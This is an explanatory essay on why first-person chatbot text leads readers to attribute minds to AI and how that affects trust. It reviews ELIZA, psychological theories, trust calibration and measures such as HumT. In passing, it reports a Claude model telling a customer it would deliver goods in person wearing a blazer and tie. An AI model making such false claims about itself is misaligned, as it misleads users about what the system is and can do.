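# Anthropomorphism in reading AI outputs: why first-person text suggests a mind, and what it does to trust

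## What anthropomorphism, mind attribution and trust mean

Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to something that is not human. People do it to animals, storms, gods and machines. Chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in writing or speech, are an unusual case because their output already contains the words people use about their own minds, such as "I think", "I'm sorry" and "I was worried". A person who said these things would be reporting a thought, a regret and a worry, and a listener would have some reason to take them at face value. Readers often do the same with a chatbot. Researchers can test whether this also leads people to believe more of a chatbot's answers than they should, provided they distinguish a few concepts that people often confuse in everyday talk.

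### ELIZA and its users

The question is about as old as the first chatbot, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built between 1964 and 1966. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained in full how the program worked, partly in the hope that the explanation would make it seem less magical. The program scans a typed sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one and compares the sentence with that keyword's templates. "It seems that you hate me" fits a template that looks for "you", then some words, then "me". The program puts the words in between into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it prints a filler such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

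The script that made ELIZA famous imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's own words. In the sample conversation, a user types that a boyfriend "says I'm depressed much of the time", and the program prints "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". We can tell that ELIZA was not sorry from the script, which Weizenbaum printed as an appendix, without needing a theory of consciousness. One rule covers users who describe themselves as sad, unhappy, depressed or sick, and has four replies with a blank for the matching word. The first is "I am sorry to hear you are ...". The user's next line contains "unhappy", so the program prints the second: "DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE UNHAPPY".

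Users still treated ELIZA as company. Some wanted privacy while they confided in it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*. Weizenbaum, who made the program, wrote that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. His account is anecdotal, because he did not say how many subjects there were or describe a procedure. In the same passage, he asked what experimental design would make the observation rigorous.

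Weizenbaum explained the effect by comparing ELIZA to a psychiatrist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and they credited the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that, Weizenbaum pointed out, they had supplied themselves. He wrote that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and he saw that a reader who sees understanding might also see judgment that deserves belief. *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use ‘I’?* (Hill, 2025) quotes his blunter warning from 1976 that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The psychologist Sherry Turkle, who worked with him, gave the name "Eliza effect"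 to the tendency to see more intelligence in a humanlike program than it has.

### Why chatbots write "I"

Today's chatbots run on language models instead of prewritten replies. A language model is a program that works out what is likely to come next in a text, adds a small piece and repeats. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Anthropic turns such a model into its chatbot Claude. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum arguments continue. Predicting a story or a forum thread well means predicting what particular people would write, so the model becomes able to write in the voices of many characters. Developers then give it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", put the customer's request in the user's part and have the model write the Assistant's part. In post-training, they shape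 the Assistant's manner by training the model further, so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely.

Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, told Hill that anything that speaks refers to itself as "I", and that models trained on writing by and about humans have a better model of being human than of being a tool. But some designers have avoided the word. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) note in *Believing Anthropomorphism* that Apple's guidelines for its voice assistant Siri advised against personal pronouns. In 2023, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to a ChatGPT refusal that began "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you". He proposed saying instead that OpenAI had designed the system not to respond to such requests, which assigns responsibility to the company, whereas the original seems to assign it to a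 speaker.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, argues in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that how "alive" a model feels depends a good deal on post-training, where developers choose which examples to reinforce and what tone they prefer. OpenAI lets ChatGPT use words like "think" and "remember" because non-technical users understand them. It also lets ChatGPT answer "how are you doing?" with "I'm doing well" because the exchange is small talk, but tries to avoid giving it a backstory or a fear of death. Jang concedes that ChatGPT still apologises more often than intended.

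Anthropic puts more weight on pre-training. *The persona selection model*, the company's summary of the same work, says "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". Marks and colleagues point to expressions of distress and joy in Claude's output, and they know of nothing in its post-training that rewards them. Outsiders can't inspect the training, so they have to take that partly on trust. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since a developer can edit a pronoun or a greeting but would find it much harder to remove a general tendency to continue text as a person would. That tendency shows in sentences no developer would have asked for. Claude, explaining why humans crave sugar, has written of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, in a navy blue blazer and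 a red tie.

A reader can see at once that the claim about the blazer is false, but "I was worried" is harder to judge because the sentence alone doesn't show whether it is true.

### The cue, the reader and the machine

A humanlike cue is a feature of a system's output or design that may prompt anthropomorphism, such as "I", an apology, small talk or a name. Anyone can count the cues in a text, but anthropomorphism happens in the reader. We can't determine whether the system has a mind by counting pronouns or surveying readers, because that is a question about the machine itself.

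Researchers have often blurred the first two. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) cites a review of 57 studies that found seven definitions of anthropomorphism, though the most common choice was to give none. Some studies meant the robot's shape and others meant what people saw in it. Axelsson and Shevlin use "anthropomorphism" for what the user perceives and "anthropomimesis" for the humanlike features that developers build in. *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the two, defining anthropomorphism as a two-way process in which designers embed cues and users project mental states in response. That definition suits the paper's purpose as a guide for designers, but not an experiment on whether a cue changes what readers believe, because it assumes the link that the experiment has to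 test. The paper also points out that designers can put a cue in by accident, and that a word like "I" or "maybe" can imply a mental state that the system doesn't have. Both points apply under any definition.

How much people anthropomorphize a machine also doesn't always match how many humanlike cues it gives. Jang reports that she and her mother waved goodbye to a driverless taxi, though it had presumably not expressed any feelings to them. Axelsson and Shevlin expect that adding many humanlike features to a plainly non-human machine will sometimes strike people as fake and make it seem less human. Their conjecture is a reason not to measure anthropomorphism by counting cues.

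Whether any current AI system has a mind is disputed. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, holds that the direct question is currently intractable, meaning that no available method can be expected to answer it. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness even for humans, and existing theories conflict so much that the same system could count as conscious under one and unconscious under another. Most experts doubt that current systems are conscious and are less sure about future ones. A chatbot's self-reports (statements about its own states, reasons or past actions) don't help much, because they imitate human ones and because post-training shapes what it says about consciousness in particular. In Comșa's example, a Google model answered "Are you conscious?" with a flat no, but still used the first person when it added "I don't have a 'self' behind the screen".

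What people believe about a model's consciousness is a separate question, and an ordinary one for social science. Jang, like Comșa, distinguishes whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems, and gives the same reason for studying the second. Both worked for companies that build chatbots when they wrote. Leaving the status of the product open is convenient for such companies, but the reasoning holds regardless. Researchers can survey whether readers think a chatbot feels guilt, and test whether an apology makes that belief more common, without knowing whether the chatbot feels guilt.

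Clancy (2026) sets out four cases, based on whether people attribute consciousness to AI systems and whether the systems have it. Two of the four are mistakes: attributing consciousness to a system that lacks it, and not attributing it to one that has it. Nobody can say which readers are mistaken without knowing whether the system is conscious, so mind attribution, crediting a system with mental states, has to be a neutral term that applies whether or not the system has them. Misplaced belief in a chatbot's answers is easier to establish, because if it gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the dose is wrong whether or not the chatbot is conscious.

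### Knowing and feeling

People can attribute some mental capacities to a thing without attributing others. The usual evidence is a survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website compared 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked about a single capacity or judgment, such as which of the two was more able to feel pain. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys and grouped 18 mental capacities into two clusters, based on which ones rose and fell together across the characters. Experience covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy and consciousness. Agency covered the other seven, which were self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on Agency and low on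 Experience.

For chatbots, the corresponding terms are experience attribution, which means crediting a system with capacities to feel, and intelligence attribution, which means crediting it with capacities such as knowing, remembering, reasoning and planning. Intelligence attribution is a little narrower than Agency, which also includes morality and self-control. Recognising emotions counts as part of Agency, separate from having them. "You sound worried" therefore suggests a capacity to notice emotion, while "I was worried", which can seem just as warm, suggests a capacity to feel it.

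The two clusters were associated with different moral judgments. How much punishment people thought a character deserved for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with Agency and only 0.22 with Experience. Reluctance to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency. The two may well affect trust differently too, since believing that a chatbot knows a lot is a clear reason to take its advice, while believing that it can feel joy is not.

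The survey has limits. Its volunteers were typically young, white and unmarried, with some college education, a profile common among users of American websites in 2007. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings and Agency for only 8%. None of the 13 characters was a chatbot, and a different set of characters might have produced different clusters.

### Trust, reliance and overtrust

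Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Cohn and colleagues, for example, had participants rate how accurate each answer was, how risky it would be if the answer were wrong, and whether they would check it against other sources. At the end, participants rated how trustworthy the system was overall. These ratings are self-reports, so they don't show whether participants would actually check an answer.

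Reliance is what a person does with the output, such as changing an answer to match the system's advice. It may not match how much the person trusts the system. A student in a hurry may call a chatbot unreliable but paste in its answer anyway, and a nurse may rate one highly but still look up the dose because the ward requires it.

Neither is a fault in itself, since depending heavily on a very accurate system is sensible. Overtrust is trust or reliance greater than the system's accuracy on the task warrants. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A reader who can't check the answers accepts 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The developer then makes the wording friendlier without changing the content, and the reader accepts 95% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones.

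| Invented example | Original wording | Friendlier wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 86 | 93 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 20 points | 10 points |

The reader's trust, measured by how often they accept the chatbot's answers, has risen even though the chatbot is no more accurate. The gap in the last row measures how well the reader tells right answers from wrong ones, and it has halved from 20 points to 10. A reader who accepted every answer would score zero.

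By a simple count, the friendlier wording leaves the reader slightly better off, with four more right answers accepted and three more wrong ones. This is only because the chatbot is usually right. At these acceptance rates, the gains and losses would cancel if it were 75% accurate, and at 50% the reader would accept three extra wrong answers for every extra right one. The count also treats all errors alike, although a wrong dose does more harm than a wrong restaurant recommendation.

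So a rise in trust alone is little evidence of whether a reader has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same increase from 86 accepted answers to 93 could come from a reader who has become much better at it, and now accepts all 80 right answers and only 13 wrong ones.

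## Psychological theories of why text suggests a speaker with a mind

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her father's new prescription, and it replies "I checked the dose and it worries me". She calls the pharmacy. She probably takes four steps before calling, most likely without noticing them. First, she assumes the words come from a speaker. Second, she attributes mental states to that speaker, in this case a memory of checking and a worry. Third, she treats the statement as testimony, which is an assertion that a listener takes as a reason to believe its content. Fourth, she trusts the testimony enough to act on it.

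An impersonal reply, "The dose is above the recommended maximum", could also prompt her to phone, without her supposing that anyone checked anything or has feelings about the result. It also gives the reason for concern, which the worried version leaves out. This makes the effect of "I" hard to test, because rewriting a sentence to remove the speaker usually changes what it claims as well.

No single theory covers all four steps. Most of the theories come from studies of people talking to each other or using much simpler machines, so applying them to chatbots involves some guesswork.

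### From "I" to a speaker

Philosophers call "I" an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it. "I" refers to whoever is speaking or writing, so a reader who understands the word expects it to refer to someone. The reader needn't conclude that whatever displays the word has a mind. Some British buses display the sign "Sorry, I'm not in service", and passengers don't think the bus is sorry, because someone at the bus company obviously chose the words. Nobody chose a chatbot's words in that way, and grammar doesn't determine whether its "I" refers to the model, to the Assistant character whose lines the model produces, or to the company that made it.

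People normally seem to treat a computer itself, rather than its programmer, as the other party in an interaction. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave all participants the same interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently. If users already had the programmer in mind, the instruction should have made no difference.

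The philosopher Paul Grice offered a more general reason why readers look for a speaker. In his 1957 article *Meaning*, he argued that spots mean measles because measles causes them, whereas a person means something by an utterance when they intend the listener to form a belief, partly through recognising that intention. On this account, to understand someone we have to work out what they were trying to get across. In Grice's later work, listeners do this by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, and so is being relevant, truthful and informative enough, and by looking for an interpretation that fits this assumption.

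"It worries me" contains no instruction, but the woman infers "don't give him the tablets yet" by considering why anyone would mention the worry. Weizenbaum's imaginary patient reasons in the same way on hearing "Tell me about boats". A reader can reason this way about the impersonal sentence too, since there would be little point in mentioning the maximum if it didn't matter, so the search for an intention doesn't depend on the pronoun. Grice's account doesn't imply that a chatbot has intentions. If it has none, then in his sense it means nothing by its sentence, and the woman has inferred the intention of a speaker who doesn't exist, though she may still have learned something true about the dose.

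### From a speaker to a mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we credit things with beliefs and goals because doing so helps us predict them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises his three ways of explaining a complex system. The physical stance explains behaviour by the mechanism that causes it, the design stance by its purpose, and the intentional stance by treating the system as an agent with intentions. Dennett liked the example of a chess computer, whose circuits determine every move. No opponent could work out the moves from the circuits during a game, but an opponent can make a decent guess in seconds by assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win.

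The intentional stance also works for chatbots, up to a point. Assuming that a chatbot "knows the maximum dose" is a reasonable basis for predicting that it will call half the dose acceptable. Assuming that it "is worried" predicts its next few sentences fairly well, since it will probably advise caution. But that assumption is a poor guide to what happens after the conversation, when a worried friend might lie awake or bring over the number of a better doctor. A reader who adopts the stance because it is convenient may not notice where it stops working.

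Descriptions can push people towards this stance. Chen and colleagues studied 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI. Three groups each watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, corresponding to Dennett's three stances, and a fourth group saw no video. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as intention or memory. The machine and tool videos changed some other attitudes but had no clear effect on these beliefs, so it may be easier to persuade people that a model has a mind than to persuade them that it doesn't.

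Dennett's account explains what mind attribution is good for, but not why people do more of it at some times than at others. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On Seeing Human*, name three factors that affect it:

- **Accessible knowledge of humans.** People anthropomorphize more when what they know about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply.
- **The wish to predict.** People want to understand and anticipate what is around them, which psychologists call effectance motivation.
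- **The wish for company.** People who lack human contact look for it elsewhere.

*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) lists robot features that bring knowledge of humans to mind, including a human shape, a voice, gestures and membership of the user's own group. A chatbot's text can do this with vocabulary alone, because readers have learned "I", "checked" and "worries" mostly from other people. The woman with the prescription also has a strong reason to want to know whether the answer is dependable, and she may want company too if she is alone with the problem at midnight.

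Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested whether the wish to predict how a thing will behave leads people to see a mind in it. Among 49 students, the more often a computer malfunctioned, the more its owner felt that it had a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In another sample of 63, malfunctions correlated at 0.34 with the feeling that the computer acted as if it had beliefs and desires. Since people with unreliable computers may differ in other ways, the researchers then ran an experiment with 32 people and 30 gadgets. One gadget was Clocky, a furry alarm clock. Some participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read that Clocky would do one or the other, and that the owner could not choose which.

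On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' ratings of mind, free will, emotion and similar traits averaged 2.02 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for predictable ones. Both figures are close to "not at all", so participants hardly believed that the gadgets were people. They also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less efficient (3.34 versus 4.11), so people can see more of a mind in a thing without thinking better of it. *Two Motivations for Two Dimensions of Mind* (2014) argues more generally that we think about friends' minds because we want to be close to them, and about enemies' minds because we need to know what they will do next.

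In a final study, Waytz and colleagues found that anthropomorphizing something made it seem more predictable and understandable. A reader who feels that she understands a chatbot may feel less need to check its answer, although the feeling has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

Many people respond to chatbots this way while knowing that they are dealing with a program. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) offers an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors could die from overlooking a predator but lost little by mistaking the wind for one, so evolution favoured people who saw agents too readily. Macrine adds that, until recently, only living bodies produced fluent and responsive conversation, so the brain treats it as a sign of one. If this theory is right, people will anthropomorphize a system more as it reproduces more of these signals, whatever they believe about it. Macrine doesn't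 report a test of this prediction. The video experiment is partial evidence against it, since changing what people heard about language models changed their ratings. But those ratings recorded considered beliefs, which could differ from the reactions during a conversation that mainly concern Macrine.

### Social habits without belief in a mind

People may also treat a computer socially without believing it has a mind. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people applied social rules to computers "mindlessly", meaning out of habit and without reflecting on what they were dealing with. Participants applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favours. They also thought that a "specialist" television set had better content than a "generalist" one. Nass and Moon argue that anthropomorphism can't explain these results.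 *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the effects appeared even when users explicitly denied that computers warranted social treatment.

Researchers call this account "computers are social actors", or CASA. If it is right, the woman might accept the chatbot's advice partly out of habitual politeness, even though she sincerely calls it just a program.

People rate someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them than when a third party does. The best-known CASA experiment, from 1994, tested whether they do the same with computers. A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test, told them they had got 8 of the 12 questions right and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. With ten people in each condition, ratings averaged 5.6 on the same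 machine and 4.5 on the other, as if people were being polite to the first computer. The computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and the experimenters avoided any language that suggested a self or emotions, so the effect, if real, doesn't need first-person text.

The original finding has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants and found an average of 5.7 on both machines. A study of that size would very probably have detected an effect as large as the original, though it could have missed a small one. Heyselaar attributes the original effect to the novelty of a computer that taught and praised, since even daily users in the early 1990s mostly typed documents and emails. The theory's founders had already rejected this explanation, arguing that experience would make no difference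 because human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially.

Another explanation is that the original result was a fluke or an overestimate, as results from ten people per group often are. Heyselaar's data can't show which explanation is right. Heyselaar also points out that today's participants may assume that all computers share data, and so may have been polite on both machines. The experiment also covers only politeness. Results with phones are mixed. In *Are People Polite to Smartphones?* (2018), Carolus and colleagues had 108 people use a phone and then rate it on that phone, on another laboratory phone or on their own phone. Ratings given on the phone being rated were kinder than those given on people's own phones, but no kinder than those given on the other laboratory phone.

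A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, supports the novelty explanation. It reports no effect among adults aged 18 to 29 but a persistent effect among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, and suggests that younger people have grown used to social cues from computers. If that finding holds, the 1994 result was probably not a fluke. *One size fits all?* (2026) supports Heyselaar's position with evidence that people acted less considerately towards robots than towards humans. This counts against the strong claim that people treat machines just like people, but it is compatible with a weaker social response to machines.

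Defenders have revised the theory more than they have disputed the failed replication. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, had already proposed that people develop separate habits for dealing with machines, instead of always using the ones they have for each other. Someone might learn to skip the greeting with a chatbot but still type "please". *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues, in reply to Heyselaar, that the theory should apply to chatbots because they are still emerging and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. The argument from novelty will weaken as people get used to chatbots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* gives some support to the argument from cues. It repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human voice, and found that the voice again increased social presence,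 the sense of being with someone, though the study's effects were generally smaller than before.

If Heyselaar is right that novelty drives the response, it should fade over the next few years as chatbots become ordinary, but if Macrine is right that the signals drive it, it should last as long as they do. The old experiments are a poor guide to which is right. *The User-In-Context Framework* points out that they typically involved single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules. Current chatbots can adapt to a user and remember earlier conversations.

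### Testimony with nobody to vouch for it

Philosophers disagree about why someone's word is a reason to believe anything. On one view, a statement is evidence in the same way as a thermometer reading. The speaker is usually right about such things, so the statement is probably true. Richard Moran and other defenders of the assurance view think this leaves out what is special about telling, which is that the speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. If a pharmacist tells a customer that a dose is too high, the customer can hold her to it and complain if she was careless. On the assurance view, her taking responsibility is part of the customer's reason to believe her, and a photograph of the label wouldn't provide that reason even if it revealed the same fact.

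"I checked the dose" sounds like someone giving their word. A pharmacist who says it without checking risks her reputation and perhaps her licence. A chatbot has no licence, and if a user complains to it, it will probably apologise without facing any consequences. The company could vouch for the answer, but companies usually warn that their chatbots make mistakes. A hospital that offered the chatbot to its patients could also accept responsibility. The assurance would then come from the hospital, and it would be just as good if the sentence began with "the system" instead of "I".

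So if the woman believes the chatbot because it seems to have given its word, the assurance view implies that she believes it for a bad reason, even if the dose is too high. But if the chatbot has a strong record on doses, its answer is evidence, and she has a good reason to trust it as far as that record goes.

Critics of the assurance view, including the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, argue that an eavesdropper has received no promise from the pharmacist, yet seems to have as much reason to believe her as the customer does. Perhaps, then, the reason to believe her comes entirely from her reliability, and her assurance adds only a right to complain. This dispute has limited relevance to chatbots, because neither side thinks that the word "I" makes an answer more likely to be true. They disagree more about what patients would lose if an equally accurate machine replaced the pharmacist.

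### Why people believe the answer

Few people go through this reasoning before they believe something. According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people accept what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from someone else. Usually they don't even consider that they might be deceived. Levine thinks this is sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and constant suspicion would make conversation exhausting. But it also means that liars often succeed. In experiments, people correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance, and they tend to err towards belief.

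These triggers are poorly suited to catching a chatbot's mistakes. A chatbot can give the wrong dose without any motive to deceive, in prose as fluent and consistent as its correct answers. The woman may know that chatbots make mistakes and still find nothing suspicious in the sentence that gives the dose. The policy also loses its justification, because most people's honesty is not evidence of how often a chatbot is right. Levine's theory is about communication between people, so applying it to chatbots is an assumption. If it does apply, readers can overtrust a chatbot without attributing a mind to it.

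Politeness may add to the effect. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) concludes from earlier research that people judge polite systems more trustworthy even when the politeness has no social function.

The idea of a machine heuristic, which Sundar developed after his work with Nass, suggests that sounding human could lower trust on factual tasks and raise it where people want sympathy or judgment. The heuristic is a rule of thumb that machines are accurate and objective but poor at intuition and feeling. People apply it when something reminds them that they are dealing with a machine. A dose is a matter of fact, so the reminder should make them trust the chatbot's answer more. "It worries me" sounds like a person and might weaken that effect. If the woman had asked whether her father seemed depressed, the same rule would make an impersonal answer less convincing.

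The heuristic isn't a reliable guide to accuracy either. It works much better for a pocket calculator than for a language model, which can present a wrong number as confidently as a right one. An impersonal style could also lead readers to trust a chatbot too much by making it look like a calculator.

### Replacing "I" with "the system"

The theories are easiest to compare using two messages that differ only in their subject. One group of readers sees "I checked the dose, and it is above the recommended maximum", and another sees "The system checked the dose, and it is above the recommended maximum".

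| Theory | Likely effect of replacing "I" with "the system" |
|---|---|
| "I" as an indexical | Readers no longer have to find a speaker for "I", but "the system" still names something that checked. |
| Grice's account of meaning | Little change, because readers still look for the point of mentioning the maximum. |
| Intentional stance | Little change, because crediting the system with knowledge predicts its answers equally well. |
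| Three-factor theory | Less mind attribution, mainly when the text has few other humanlike cues. |
| Computers as social actors | Little change, because the 1994 experiment found politeness without "I". |
| Assurance view | Less of an impression that someone vouches for the answer, so less trust from readers who relied on that. |
| Truth-default theory | Little change, unless the wording strikes readers as odd enough to arouse suspicion. |
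| Machine heuristic | More trust on factual questions and less on questions that call for intuition or sympathy. |

The assurance view is a theory of what gives people good reason to believe, so its row describes readers who already reason that way. The three-factor theory's prediction depends on the rest of the text. Waytz and colleagues note that the wish to predict a thing leads people to anthropomorphize it only if it can bring a humanlike image to mind; otherwise, they make sense of it in some other way. Removing "I" from a terse dosage alert might remove the only such cue, but a long, chatty reply would still have plenty of others, including "checked".

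For factual questions, the machine heuristic, people's tendency to assume that machines are accurate, conflicts with any theory that people trust a more humanlike speaker more. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, found no overall effect of using "I" rather than "The system" among 1,530 American adults. That result fits the theories that predict little change. It would also fit two effects that cancelled out, if "I" made the speaker seem more like someone to believe but less like an accurate machine. Liao and Sundar have also compared the two wordings, but an average difference in trust from either experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would need to measure mind attribution and trust separately, and to compare factual questions with ones where people want sympathy.

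## Measuring how humanlike chatbot text is

Replacing "I" with "the system" changes one humanlike cue, but an ordinary chatbot reply may contain a dozen others. Researchers have tried to find out which cues matter to readers, which ones chatbots produce, and how often.

### Cues that make a writer seem human

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked 4,600 people to read self-descriptions from online profiles and judge which ones a language model had written. The real profiles came from Airbnb hosts, users of a dating site and freelancers looking for work. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no difference, nor did telling others after each answer whether it was correct.

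But the participants agreed with each other more often than chance would predict, so they must have been using some of the same cues. They were more likely to judge a profile human if it had more first-person pronouns or more words about family, though neither feature was related to whether a human or an AI had written it. Contractions misled participants, who took them as a sign of a human writer when they were more typical of the AI profiles. First-person speech made up only 4% of the reasons participants gave for their judgments, so many of them may have responded to "I" without noticing it.

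Nonsensical or repetitive text was a better clue, and a simple rule that flagged profiles containing it would have been right 58.8% of the time. When the researchers selected AI profiles with the features that readers associate with people, new participants rated them as human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles by real people. One of the selected freelancer profiles began "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two".

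The experiments used older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the participants didn't know whether each writer was a person. Chatbot users usually know they are dealing with a machine. The experiments show that readers associate "I" with human authors, but they don't show that "I" makes readers see a mind in something they know is a machine.

### Lists of humanlike wording

In *Mirages*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) sort the cues that make chatbots and voice assistants seem human into voice, content, style and role. Content includes most of the cues that matter in written text, such as opinions, expressions of empathy, apologies that accept blame, claims to have a body or a family, and the word "I". They argue that a system seems human because of the combined effect of many cues, not because of any single one.

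The main example from Abercrombie and colleagues is a reply to the question "Don't you love the feeling of sun on your skin?" The chatbot uses the first person to deny having a body, experiences or emotions, much as the Google model did to deny having a "self", and then adds "I understand that many people enjoy" it. In their alternative, "language models" have no body or emotions, and "the data used to develop this model suggests" that people enjoy the sun. This removes the cues but adds a claim about the training data.

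*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts wording that can make AI text seem humanlike into 19 types. The team gathered 395 outputs that someone had described as humanlike or harmful, from 50 sources, mostly news articles and social media posts. At least two researchers annotated each output. The team also suggests five things to look for in a new text: signs of inner states, social position, a physical existence, autonomy and skill in communicating.

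Some of the 19 types can lead readers to attribute intelligence to a chatbot. For example, when Claude 3 Opus was given a pile of documents with an odd sentence about pizza hidden among them, it wrote that it suspected the sentence was a joke or a test of whether it was paying attention. Other types can lead readers to attribute experience to a chatbot, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote "Please don't hate me". Others imply a life outside the conversation, as when Meta AI mentioned an "almost-new" air conditioner that it said it had never used.

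The researchers chose striking cases and labelled them generously, because readers differ in what they find humanlike. The list therefore shows the range of humanlike wording but not how common any of it is. It also includes wording that developers may have good reason to keep. For example, "I'm not sure" is a humanlike cue, but it could stop someone from relying on a wrong answer. DeVrio and colleagues point out that the phrase could also backfire by suggesting that the system judges its own limits well.

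### HumT, a score for humanlike tone

If one reply apologises and another makes a joke, a list of humanlike behaviours can't be used to decide which is more humanlike. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, propose a single score, HumT, calculated with GPT-2. It compares how well a text fits as something a person said with how well it fits as something an "it" said.

They take the first 300 characters of the text and put "He said", "She said" and "It said" in front of it in turn. GPT-2 gives a probability for each of the three results. They add the first two probabilities, divide by the third and take the natural logarithm, after averaging over 100 runs to reduce noise:

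HumT = ln [ (P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)) / P("It said" + text) ]

Suppose the first two probabilities for "Happy to help!" add up to 3 in a million and the third is 1 in a million. The ratio is 3, and the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. For a line of code, the figures might be 1 in a million and 2 in a million, which gives ln 0.5, or about −0.7. A higher score means the text sounds more like a particular person talking.

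These are probabilities of the whole string, including the opening phrase, so the score also depends on how common the phrases are. If GPT-2 gave "He said" and "She said" a combined probability five times that of "It said", a text that suited all three equally well would score ln 5, about 1.6, instead of zero. Every score would shift by the same amount, so comparisons between texts would still be sound, but a score of zero would have no special meaning. Cheng and colleagues plot the numerator against the denominator and find them similar. That is only mildly reassuring, because the log probability of a 300-character passage is a large negative number, which would make a shift of one or two hard to see.

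Their check against human judgment is more useful. Four students read 60 chatbot replies and 60 texts from the web, and judged whether each was more likely to come from a humanlike or a non-humanlike entity. They agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa above 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Texts that most of the students called humanlike scored higher on average, and positive scores tended to go with humanlike labels. However, the students worked on closely related research and knew the project, so they may have shared the researchers' idea of what sounds human.

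Cheng and colleagues found that chatbot replies scored as less humanlike than people's answers to the same prompts, but more humanlike than ordinary web text. Because models learn from web text in pre-training, the researchers attribute the humanlike tone to post-training. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because most web pages aren't written in reply to anyone. People's answers scored higher than the chatbots', so a model that imitated those answers could score well without post-training. A better test would score the same model's replies before and after post-training.

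The features most strongly associated with a high HumT score included "I", other pronouns and words that convey warmth, while long words and analytical language were associated with low scores. HumT also correlated at 0.87 with a measure of social closeness, which Cheng and colleagues calculated in the same way from phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". GPT-2 produced both scores, so the correlation shows which kinds of language go together in its training data, not whether readers feel close to a chatbot with a high score.

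### Whether people prefer a less humanlike tone

Developers often collect pairs of replies to the same prompt and record which one a rater prefers. Cheng and colleagues scored more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets for how humanlike they were. In all five preference datasets, the preferred replies were less humanlike on average. The differences were small, and the largest, in PRISM, was about 4% in the probability ratio. Greetings were a possible exception. There, the preferred replies scored as slightly more humanlike, but that difference could easily have been chance.

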